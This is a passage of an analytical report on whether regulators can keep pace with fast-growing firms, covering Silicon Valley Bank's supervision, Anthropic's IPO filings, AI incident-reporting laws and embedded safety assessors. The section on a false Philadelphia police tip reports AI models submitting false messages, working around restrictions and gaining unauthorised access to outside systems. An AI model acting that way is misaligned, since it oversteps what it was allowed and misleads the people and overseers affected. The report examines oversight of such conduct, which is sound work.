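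Physical evidence also does not identify the firms that use the computing. An electricity company knows who pays the bill for a site, but the operator may rent its chips to thousands of customers, and the same chips can train a model one day and process insurance claims the next. Some of those customers will be in other countries, and some American firms use servers abroad. An automated firm that did all its work on rented computers could grow substantially without appearing separately in any of these data, unlike the companies in Critch's production web, which build factories and power stations.

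Companies that rent out AI know who their customers are and already count the tokens each one uses. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes an index based on these records. Providers could convert the counts to a common unit and report totals by industry and region. Such an index would be much faster than annual surveys and would measure how heavily each industry relies on AI. Because the totals would be anonymous, a regulator could learn that token use in insurance had tripled without learning which insurer was responsible.

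### Asking businesses whether they use AI

The Census Bureau asks American businesses whether they use AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey and publishes the results every two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 percent of firms were using AI at the end of 2025. The survey's figures are only weeks old when they appear, so they are some of the most recent official data on AI.

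Small changes in the questions can greatly change the answers. Highfill and Samuels combined four sets of results from this survey and the slower Annual Business Survey.

| Period covered | Survey | Used AI, percent | Did not know, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | Annual, 2019 edition | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| 2021 | Annual, 2022 edition | 4.8 | Not an option |
| 2020–2022 | Annual, 2023 edition | 5.2 | 24.6 |
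| 2023 | Fortnightly | 4.4 | 14.4 |

Differences between the survey questions probably explain why the table shows business use of AI falling in 2023, just after ChatGPT had made the technology famous. The 2023 edition of the annual survey covered three years, defined AI as a branch of computer science that makes machines intelligent, and let firms say that they had only tested it, which Highfill and Samuels counted as use. The fortnightly survey covered the previous two weeks, defined AI as software that does tasks normally requiring human intelligence, and offered only yes, no and don't know as answers.

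The "don't know" answers could matter more than the wording of the definition. In the 2023 edition, almost five times as many firms were unsure as said they used AI. If one in five of the unsure firms had used it, the true rate would have been nearly double the reported one. Highfill and Samuels recommend asking the same questions every year and consider removing the "don't know" option, as the 2022 edition did.

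The fortnightly survey's method changed in late 2025. In a summary of Allen's research, Gowder reports the growth in AI use only up to that change, and the 18 percent recorded afterwards is not directly comparable with the earlier figures.

Other surveys produce much higher numbers, partly because they count differently. TechInformed contrasts the 18 percent with an estimate of 78 percent that weights firms by employment. Both figures can be correct because firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but have 56 percent of the employees, and they have adopted AI sooner than small firms.

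Neither a count of firms that use AI nor a count weighted by employment would give much weight to an automated firm. Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, argues that researchers need to know what firms use AI for as well as how many use it, and a yes-or-no question cannot show what they use it for. A company run almost entirely by software and a café that used a chatbot to write its menu would both answer yes. They would count equally in a count of firms, and the café might well count for more in one weighted by employment because it could have more staff.

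## Silicon Valley Bank: inspectors behind a bank that tripled in size

Bank examiners learn far more about a firm than a yes-or-no survey reveals, but they can still fall behind as it grows. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served American technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them, had examiners throughout its fastest growth. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), its main federal supervisor, reported in a 2023 review that SVB's assets rose from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. At that rate, they doubled about every 15 months. In March 2023 the bank failed within two days of announcing a loss.

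People ran SVB, and its troubles had nothing to do with automation. But its supervisors had legal access, recent figures and managers to question, which is more than most officials would have at an automated firm.

### How examiners rate and correct a bank

At the end of an examination, US supervisors score a bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, known by their initials as CAMELS. Liquidity is the bank's ability to pay customers when they want their money, and market risk includes changes in interest rates. Examiners also give an overall score, which they decide by judgement rather than by averaging the six.

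When examiners want a bank to fix something, they issue a formal finding called a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". They can also note a weakness without issuing a finding, which puts less pressure on the bank. For serious problems, they can take enforcement action, which often starts with a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement on what the bank will do.

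Supervisors decide how much attention to give a bank largely by its size. The Federal Reserve puts American banks with assets of $10 billion to $100 billion in a regional group, where one official leads the supervision of each bank and a computer model helps to set the examination hours. Banks above $100 billion get a dedicated team. Between examinations, the team meets managers and reads internal risk reports, sometimes every week. It also examines several banks on the same subject to compare them. Eight banks whose failure could damage the global financial system have a separate programme. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has long gone further by stationing resident examiners inside the biggest national banks.

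### A large bank with a small bank's supervision

At the start of 2018, SVB had just over $50 billion in assets, the threshold for the large-bank group at the time. That July, the Fed raised the threshold to $100 billion after a new law eased the rules for mid-sized banks. The Fed estimated that the change delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years.

The main criticism in the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) was that regional supervision "did not evolve" with the bank's risks. The law firm Davis Polk, which compared the inspector general's findings with the Fed's own, notes that examiners spent fewer hours on SVB in 2020 than in 2018. The model that guided their hours was developed for community banks and added no time for rapid growth. Many of the examiners had experience mainly with smaller banks, and in March 2019 they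 failed to notice that SVB lacked proper liquidity management. The Fed paused examinations in 2020 because of the pandemic, while SVB kept growing.

Supervisors also did not prepare the bank for the stricter standards ahead. Staff told the Fed's reviewers that senior officials did not want them to apply large-bank requirements before SVB reached $100 billion in assets. The threshold was also based on a four-quarter average. If a bank doubles in size every 15 months, its average reaches $100 billion when its current assets are about $120 billion, roughly four months after they passed the threshold.

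The Fed dates SVB's move to the large-bank group to February 2021, but there was no plan for the move. In March the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised SVB together with California's banking regulator, asked for 12 more staff to make a team of 20. It got approval in June. The old team finished its annual ratings in the meantime, and on 3 May it rated SVB 2 (satisfactory) overall and 1 for liquidity. The new team took over in July. At the end of 2022 it still had only 15 full-time members.

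An automated firm that doubled every three months would have grown from $50 billion to $100 billion in the time it took to approve the extra staff.

### What the new team saw, and when it acted

The new team saw problems quickly. On 2 November 2021 it issued six findings on liquidity, covering areas such as stress tests and the plan for raising cash in an emergency. That autumn it also considered rating the parent company's governance deficient. But the team and other Fed officials decided the evidence was not yet strong enough, because the previous team had called the company satisfactory only a few months before. They postponed the rating until they had examined governance in more detail.

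Inspectors issued Silicon Valley Bank's new CAMELS ratings on 17 August 2022, more than 15 months after the previous ones. The bank's management and overall scores fell to 3, or less than satisfactory. Its liquidity score fell only from strong to satisfactory, despite the inspectors' findings in November 2021.

Rising interest rates were the other problem. SVB had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds at fixed rates. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year and costs $100 is worth only about $76 once new bonds pay 4.5 percent. A bank that intends to keep a bond until it is repaid can leave it on the balance sheet at roughly what it cost, so even a balance sheet that SVB filed on time could contain prices from before rates rose. But accounting rules require banks to disclose the market value in the notes, where any supervisor or investor could have seen the losses.

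In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners identified weaknesses in how SVB managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no finding on it until November 2022. They also planned to lower the market-risk score, but the bank failed before they did.

| Problem | When supervisors knew | Later step | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak management of interest-rate risk | 2020 examination | Finding, 15 November 2022 | At least 18 months |
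| Weak liquidity planning | 2 November 2021 | Lower liquidity score, 17 August 2022 | Over 9 months |
| Weak governance | Autumn 2021 | Lower management score, 17 August 2022 | About 10 months |
| Governance formally rated deficient | 17 August 2022 | Memorandum of understanding | Still a draft after nearly 7 months |

The memorandum took a long time partly because several offices had to agree on the text and partly because they waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add to it. In 2021, staff told SVB to expect a separate memorandum about its computer systems, then dropped the plan because they thought policymakers would not support it.

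On 1 December 2022 the team sent senior officials a memo on how SVB would cope with a recession. Clients had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, or 12.5 percent of their balances. The memo warned that further withdrawals could force the bank to sell bonds at a loss.

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold and said it needed to raise capital. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, so most of its customers' money was at risk if the bank failed, and many of those customers were start-ups backed by the same investors. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, almost as much as they had over most of 2022, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave the next day. Together those sums were about 80 percent of the deposits SVB had held at the end of 2022. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

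The run was too fast for any examination timetable, so supervisors needed to act before it began, while the bank still had time to raise capital or arrange to borrow against its bonds.

### Who was to blame

All the main reviews primarily blame SVB's managers and directors. The bank failed its own liquidity stress tests, removed protection against rising interest rates, and changed the assumptions in its risk models so that its risks looked smaller. The reviewers disagree about why supervisors did not stop this.

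Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published the first review in April 2023. In it, the Fed blamed its own slowness and search for consensus, as well as the looser rules that followed the 2018 law. It reported that staff had felt pressure under the previous vice chair, Randal Quarles, to reduce the burden on banks and gather more proof before acting. No written policy required this, and the Fed said the effect on SVB was hard to judge. It also said stricter rules might not have saved the bank but would probably have made it more resilient.

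In his report that September, the inspector general criticised the staff more strongly. According to Davis Polk, he found that the looser rules had weakened supervision only while SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, and he did not blame a change of culture under Quarles. In June 2022 the Fed's Board had put SVB's parent on a watch list for high interest-rate risk, but the examination team still concentrated on the bank's procedures and gave too little attention to the losses on its bonds. A group led by Sheila Bair, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), argued that supervisors should not have needed special large-bank standards to recognise such basic mismanagement.

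Davis Polk prefers the inspector general's account because he was more independent and had more time. The firm also concludes that the Fed should not tighten the rules for banks with more than $100 billion in assets, which many large banks would welcome. The inspector general's narrower reading of the 2018 law doesn't settle whether the Fed should tighten those rules, since they could be too loose even if they didn't cause this failure.

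Michelle Bowman, the current vice chair for supervision, commissioned another review from the consulting firm Starling because the 2023 review was rushed and limited in scope, according to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*. Bowman announced the first results in September 2026 and said that staff "knew, or should have known" about the vulnerabilities by March 2022. According to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026), Starling found that examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to risk being wrong. It also found that neither Quarles nor the 2018 law caused the delays.

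Senators have questioned Starling's independence. In a letter to Bowman, released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they wrote that the firm appeared to have close ties to Quarles and that Bowman herself had voted for the 2019 rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the findings an attempt to rewrite history. The Fed did not release the full report with the September findings. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the findings as an assessment of three earlier government reviews.

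The findings have also changed. EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026) reports that in October, Bowman said officials had known of the main risks at least nine months before the bank failed, or by about June 2022. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports that by the end of November, a second Starling review had found that staff took substantial action but did not solve the problems. The review blamed the division of authority between the Fed's Board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks. This second account fits the dated record better than the claim that supervisors did nothing.

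Bowman also said that none of the 54 findings issued to SVB from 2019 onward required it to address its core financial risks. That is too strong, because the Fed's list of the 31 findings still open when the bank failed includes the six on liquidity and the one on interest rates. Judging by their titles, those seven called for better plans, limits and models, but did not order the bank to hold fewer long-term bonds or rely less on uninsured deposits. SVB could therefore have complied with all seven and still been exposed to a run.

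### Missing information and slow decisions

Until mid-2021, supervisors knew too little about SVB. They had its quarterly figures and could see it growing, but they spent fewer hours on the bank and reviewed its liquidity only to a limited extent. Rapid growth weakened supervision in this period because the bank outgrew its examiners' experience and its satisfactory ratings soon reflected a much smaller company.

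From November 2021, the main problem was that supervisors were slow to make decisions. SVB ended 2022 with about $210 billion in assets, roughly the same as a year earlier, so older records of its size were no longer far off. Interest rates and deposits were changing, but supervisors had current information on both. They took nine months to lower a rating, so getting the same figures a month sooner would have made little difference.

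The supervisors' caution is easier to criticise in hindsight. Downgrading a sound bank can harm it, and a bank is entitled to ask for evidence. SVB's managers expected interest rates to fall again in 2023, and if they had been right, the bond losses would have shrunk. The speed at which depositors withdrew their money also surprised almost everyone. But the interest-rate weaknesses had appeared in three examinations, and asking the bank to correct them did not require predicting a run.

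An automated firm could make both problems worse. If it doubled in size every three months, it would grow eightfold while examiners spent nine months gathering enough evidence to change its rating. Examiners would probably also need longer to reach a judgement. SVB's business was fairly simple, and the people who had bought the bonds could explain their decisions. At a firm where software made such decisions, examiners might spend the first months finding out what the software had done.

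### Bank supervision in late 2026

US agencies have since tried to make supervisors act faster on serious risks, while having them examine less and issue findings less often.

Under Bowman, the Fed has cut its supervision division by about 30 percent. Examination teams must now report every month to senior officials on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. If those officials decide promptly, this addresses a delay that more frequent data would not have reduced. According to Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, the Fed also announced in October 2026 that it would organise supervision into five regions, each with one leader.

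Under an OCC and FDIC rule that took effect on 2 November, examiners can now issue a matter requiring attention only if they find a violation of law or a likely material effect on a bank's finances. Sanneh (2026) reported the rule in August in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. The FDIC is also closing most of its open findings, according to *Most Open Bank Exam Criticisms Are Going Away. Small Banks Win* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter. The rule would not have covered SVB, whose federal supervisor was the Fed, but Bowman has moved the Fed in the same direction.

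SVB offers evidence for and against requiring examiners to show likely financial harm. Its managers had 31 open findings, many about computer systems and paperwork, and a shorter list might have directed their attention to the bonds and deposits. But SVB's examiners waited because they thought they needed more proof. The requirement could lengthen such waits, especially at a firm whose business is new and whose losses have not yet appeared. Whether it does will depend on how much evidence the agencies demand in practice.

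In September 2026 the agencies raised the size limit for an 18-month examination cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion, as Congress had required, so more small banks can be examined less often. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026) specifies that a bank must be well managed and well capitalised to qualify, and that supervisors will keep monitoring it off-site between examinations. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* that up to 188 more banks may be eligible.

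Six more months between examinations matters little for a bank that grows by a few percent a year, but a $5 billion bank growing as fast as SVB did would have about $11 billion after 18 months. Its quarterly returns would show the growth in time to bring the next examination forward, but someone would have to decide to do so. The Fed is also preparing a proposal to adjust its own size thresholds every five years for inflation and economic growth. The 2018 change shows the risk of raising a threshold, because a firm that is about to cross the old threshold then spends longer under lighter supervision.

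### Inspections in mining

Unlike most American workplaces, mines are inspected on a fixed cycle. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 requires inspectors to examine every underground mine in full at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. Congress based those frequencies on danger, whereas the frequency of bank examinations depends on a bank's size and condition. Neither schedule speeds up automatically when a firm grows quickly.

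An examination timetable based on growth would be easy to calculate. If supervisors had to examine a firm each time it grew by 50 percent, SVB would have had an examination about every nine months at its 2019 to 2021 pace. An automated firm that doubled every month would need one every 18 days, which is too little time to finish a full examination before starting the next.

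## AI developers: financial filings, safety reports and resident assessors

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, is one of the few large companies that have grown too fast for quarterly reporting to keep up. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later. At that rate, it doubled about every 3.3 months. Anthropic is not an automated firm, since it had 5,300 employees in September 2026. But it was private for that whole year and then published its accounts, so we can compare what outsiders believed with what was happening.

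### What outsiders knew while the companies were private

According to *Anthropic's S-1* by Augment, a platform for trading private companies' shares, outsiders had three sources on Anthropic's finances in June 2026: the company's funding round announcements, investor materials that reached the press, and a competitor's prospectus.

Most of the revenue figures were run rates, which scale up revenue from a recent period to a full year. A company that takes in $1 billion in June has a run rate of $12 billion. Anthropic's was $4 billion in July 2025 and more than $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. By late May 2026 it was $47 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. These figures were only weeks old and were roughly right. Anthropic's actual revenue in the second quarter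 of 2026 was $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion a year.

They were also easy to misread. Your AI Reference (2026) compared the $47 billion with "$10 billion in annual revenue the prior year", but the $10 billion was probably a run rate from the end of that year. Anthropic's later filings show it took in $2.6 billion in the first nine months of 2025. To reach $10 billion for the year, it would have needed $7.4 billion in the fourth quarter, far more than the roughly $4.7 billion it took in during the first quarter of 2026.

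Differences in how companies count revenue also made comparisons between them unreliable. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company's marketplace and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic could report revenue of $100 and a cost of $20, or revenue of $80. Futurum Group warned that Anthropic used the first method, which made it look larger than rivals that used the second.

Outsiders knew much less about costs. One of the few firm figures came from the prospectus SpaceX published on 20 May. Your AI Reference, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing at a data centre in Memphis, although either company could end the contract with 90 days' notice. A supplier's accounts can reveal a customer's spending, but only if the supplier has to publish them and the contract is large enough to matter to its investors.

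Analysts filled the remaining gaps with estimates. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, scored Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 in June and noted that three of the five components depended on disclosures that did not yet exist. It still expected the final score to fall between 7.5 and 8.8.

OpenAI remains private, so outsiders still learn about its finances from sources such as Microsoft's accounts. Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI and includes a share of its losses in its own results. In October 2025, Microsoft reported that those losses had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in one quarter, which implied that OpenAI had lost roughly $10 billion in that quarter. The Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI has filed confidentially to go public and will probably list its shares in 2027.

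### What Anthropic's filing disclosed, and how late

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had given the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus. Part of a draft leaked in late September. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge. Anthropic published the full document on 26 October, so SEC staff could read its accounts 147 days before the public could. Anthropic added third-quarter results on 2 November.

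| Period | Revenue, $ billion | First public filing | Days after the period ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 1.2 | 26 October 2026 | 483 |
| January to March 2026 | 4.7 | 26 October 2026 | 209 |
| April to June 2026 | 11.6 | 26 October 2026 | 118 |
| July to September 2026 | 17.0 | 2 November 2026 | 33 |

The second-quarter figure reflects Anthropic's average pace of sales around the middle of May, more than five months before the company published it. Revenue grew by 47 percent over the next quarter, a rate that doubles revenue every 5.4 months. If that growth rate continued into October, Anthropic's pace of sales on publication day was about twice what its newest official figure showed.

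Projecting the latest growth rate forward to correct for the delay would have given a worse estimate, because Anthropic's growth slowed sharply over the summer. Revenue had risen by 144 percent between the first and second quarters. Another rise at that rate would have brought third-quarter revenue to $28 billion, about two thirds more than the actual $17 billion.

Some people accused Anthropic of hiding that slowdown by leaving the third quarter out of its first public filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought this unlikely, because the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier and the company was not equipped to prepare full statements to the required standard so quickly. Anthropic filed them a week later. By then Bloomberg had reported revenue of $16.8 billion, which was nearly right, and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, compared with 15 percent in Anthropic's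 filing.

The filings added most on costs and obligations, which a run rate does not show. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company mainly blamed the loss on computing capacity bought at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts that spending at $5 billion. Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure.

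Official figures also need explanation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. But $72.4 billion of that loss was a charge for the rising value of notes that investors could convert into shares. In the same period, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

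Anthropic's shares were due to start trading on 19 November, and the company now has to report on the SEC's timetable. A company in its first year of SEC reporting gets the longest deadlines whatever its size, so Anthropic's annual report for 2026 is due by 31 March 2027. It will probably announce results sooner. If it doesn't, its September balance sheet will be 182 days old by then, and at the summer's pace sales could have doubled again.

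### The proposal to report twice a year

In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting listed companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S. Companies would choose once a year by ticking a box on their annual report. The new form would have the same deadlines and accountant's review as the quarterly report, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026).

Under the quarterly timetable, a large company's latest balance sheet could be 131 days old on 9 August 2024. With half-yearly reports, the latest balance sheet that day would have been the one for 31 December 2023, which was 222 days old. The table applies the growth formula to both ages.

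| Firm doubles every | True size / recorded size at 131 days | At 222 days |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Six months | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 5.4 months (Anthropic's sales, summer 2026) | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Three months | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Month | 20 | 157 |

In late winter the age would rise further, to 244 days on 29 February 2024, compared with 152 under quarterly reporting.

Half-yearly totals would also make changes in growth harder to see. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. From the half-year total of $16.3 billion alone, readers could not have known that sales had more than doubled between the two quarters, and they would not have seen the summer slowdown until the annual report.

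The SEC estimates that a company that switched would save $198,000 a year, because three quarterly reports cost about $330,000 to prepare and one half-yearly report would cost $132,000. That saving would be trivial for Anthropic but significant for a small biotechnology company with no sales, whose investors care more about clinical trials than quarterly accounts. The SEC also hopes that more companies would list their shares, and fewer would leave the market, if reporting cost less. FCLTGlobal, which promotes long-term investment, supports the proposal because it believes the quarterly cycle distorts managers' decisions and that listing has become less attractive because private companies disclose so much less.

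The listing argument is the most relevant to automated firms. The public would gain two reports a year from each private firm that publishes nothing now and listed because of the lighter rules, but would lose two from each listed firm that switched to them. The SEC cannot predict how many companies would do either. Anthropic, for one, went public while quarterly reporting was compulsory.

Evidence that quarterly reports make managers short-sighted is mixed. The SEC cites a European study in which companies that had to start reporting quarterly manipulated their operations more, for example by overproducing or cutting discretionary spending. Studies of Britain and Singapore found little effect on investment. In a CFA Institute survey of investors, 85 percent of respondents thought managers' pay and incentives mattered significantly more to long-term decisions than a 90-day change in reporting.

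Opponents mostly worry about what happens between reports. The Shadow SEC, a group of academics, points out in a statement published by the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) that American companies have no general duty to announce important news promptly. European companies do, so half-yearly accounts leave a smaller gap in Europe. MFA (2026), which represents hedge funds and similar investors, calculates that if less information raised companies' cost of equity by 0.05 percentage points, shareholders would lose between $94 billion and $177 billion. The calculation does not show that the cost would rise by that much. MFA also objects that managers could choose half-yearly reporting when they expected bad news. A firm about to reorganise could do the same, although it would have to decide at the start of the year.

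In practice, the change might be smaller than either side suggests. Rice Business notes that companies usually announce their earnings before they file the quarterly report. The report is useful because every company fills it in the same way, so readers can compare them. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026) published a forecast that many companies would switch but keep releasing quarterly figures, at least initially. Lenders also often require quarterly or even monthly accounts, so a company's bank might still receive quarterly figures if the company stopped publishing them.

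MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* reports a count by Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, in which 99.5 percent of more than 170,000 original letters from the public opposed the plan as of 8 August. The SEC had not adopted the proposal by late November, when Knowledge at Wharton published a critique by four professors who thought the agency had overstated the benefits and understated the harms. Only two of the SEC's five seats were filled by then, which Behar (2026) had complained about in October in *A one-person quorum*.

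### Deadlines for safety reports

Anthropic's prospectus also contained some information about safety, because a company selling shares must describe the main risks to investors. It disclosed that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. But a prospectus has to cover a risk only if it could affect the value of the shares, and other laws now deal with dangers to the public.

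Some of these laws require companies to report how they manage risk in general, either on a schedule or whenever they release a model. Incident reports describe a particular event and are due within a set time after the company discovers it.

| Rules | Scheduled reports | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework, reviewed yearly; a report with each new model; a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
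| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Published safety framework | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A report on each new model, with updates at least every six months for a company's most capable models | 2 to 15 days after the company becomes aware, depending on the harm |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but doesn't set specific deadlines. Those are in the code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily. A developer that signs has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It then has to send updates at least every four weeks until the problem is resolved.

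A developer may use its best model internally for months before releasing it. California's summary of risks from internal use covers that period, while a report due on release would come too late. The summary goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. The office also receives the incident reports, and from January 2027 it must publish anonymised information about them once a year. State officials might therefore learn of an incident within two weeks of its discovery, while the public waits a year for the anonymised version.

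The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. Neither deadline limits how long a company can take to report an incident.

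### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

An incident in July 2026 shows how long it can take for any legal deadline to begin. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

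The public learned of the tip on 9 October, ten to fourteen weeks after Claude sent it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described it along with other cases in which Claude had acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

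California's 15-day and New York's 72-hour reporting deadlines would not have prevented this delay, because both periods start only when the company knows about an incident. A company that is slow to look for problems can therefore still meet both deadlines. The false tip, which the police marked as spam, probably did not have to be reported anyway, because California's definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damage.

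The recipient did not provide a faster warning either. Treating the message as spam limited the harm, but police who dismiss a message as spam have little reason to find out who sent it.

This was one minor event at a company that was testing its models and had a strong interest in finding such behaviour, so it is weak evidence of the average delay. An automated firm might take longer to notice a false message, since its AI systems would send outsiders many legitimate ones every day. If such a firm doubled its number of AI agents every month, it would have four times as many by the time it discovered a mistake two months old.

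### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October and November 2026, both companies announced that they would let outside assessors work inside them. The main assessor is METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without human help. OpenAI also chose Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop methods for examining how models work.

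| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | Mid-November 2026 |
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Each organisation publishes independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

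Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI has admitted more organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026), but an assessor who found a problem outside the agreed scope might be unable to pursue it.

METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in February 2026. METR staff read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review, and they received answers to more than two dozen questions. That is a lot of access for an outside reviewer, but the work still began with a document that Anthropic had written. An assessor with an employee's continuing access can look for problems that the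 company did not think to write about, and can ask about an incident while staff still remember it.

Assessors can also shorten the delay between a company discovering an incident and an outsider first learning of it. If Anthropic's staff found another false police tip, METR's people could learn of it from colleagues or internal records instead of waiting for an announcement. To find one before Anthropic did, they would have to search the records of what its models had done. Six people could read only a tiny fraction of those records, so they would need software to do most of the searching.

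An investigation after an incident needs a different kind of access from a general review. In July METR outlined the questions that outside investigators should answer when an AI agent acts against people's intentions, and the access they might need. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to investigate such incidents. An assessor with its own funding can publish a report that the company dislikes without risking its income.

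AI developers have legitimate reasons to limit assessors' access. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but every outsider who can read a developer's secrets gives thieves another target. This is an argument for restricting what assessors can copy or take away and, to some extent, for redaction.

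### What depends on the company's consent

Anthropic and OpenAI invited their assessors, agreed terms with them and could presumably decline to renew the agreements, whereas a bank cannot refuse to admit its examiners. A listed company chooses its financial auditor, but it must have one and must promptly announce a change. No comparable rule covers safety assessors. But California requires large developers to describe the role of outside evaluators when they release a new model, so the public might eventually notice that an assessor had left.

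Assessors also cannot order a company to do anything. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had formal powers and still took nine months to lower its rating. METR's staff do not need a regulator's approval to reach a conclusion, which could make them faster. But their influence comes almost entirely from publishing, so redactions and delays matter more than they would for a bank examiner, who can act on confidential information. Readers lose little when a narrow redaction hides a trade secret, but they have to take a conclusion on trust if the evidence for it is removed.

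Competition may limit what companies do voluntarily. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would host embedded evaluators even if competitors did not, but would adopt other measures to slow AI development only if the whole industry did. A developer could also avoid scrutiny by not inviting evaluators.

These arrangements would also reveal little about automated firms that rent AI from a developer. Assessors at Anthropic can examine Claude and how Anthropic tests it, but they have no right to enter an insurer or a trading company that uses Claude to make decisions. The developer may not know what such a customer is doing. Anthropic estimated in its prospectus that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in 2026 came from customers that it later found to be violating its usage policies. On revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months, that would be $1.7 billion to $2.3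 billion.

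## The 2010 flash crash and the record built to follow automated trading

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Regulators needed almost five months to publish a full account of what happened. After the crash, the SEC set out to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, to which American stockbrokers and exchanges must report every order they handle, including the many that are fully automated. A company that rents an AI model, by contrast, rarely has to tell anyone what the model decides.

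### A sale that fed on trading volume

Share prices were already falling that day because of worries about European government debt. At about 2:32 p.m., an investment firm started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), then a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, valued the contracts at over $4 billion. Press reports identified the seller as the fund manager Waddell & Reed.

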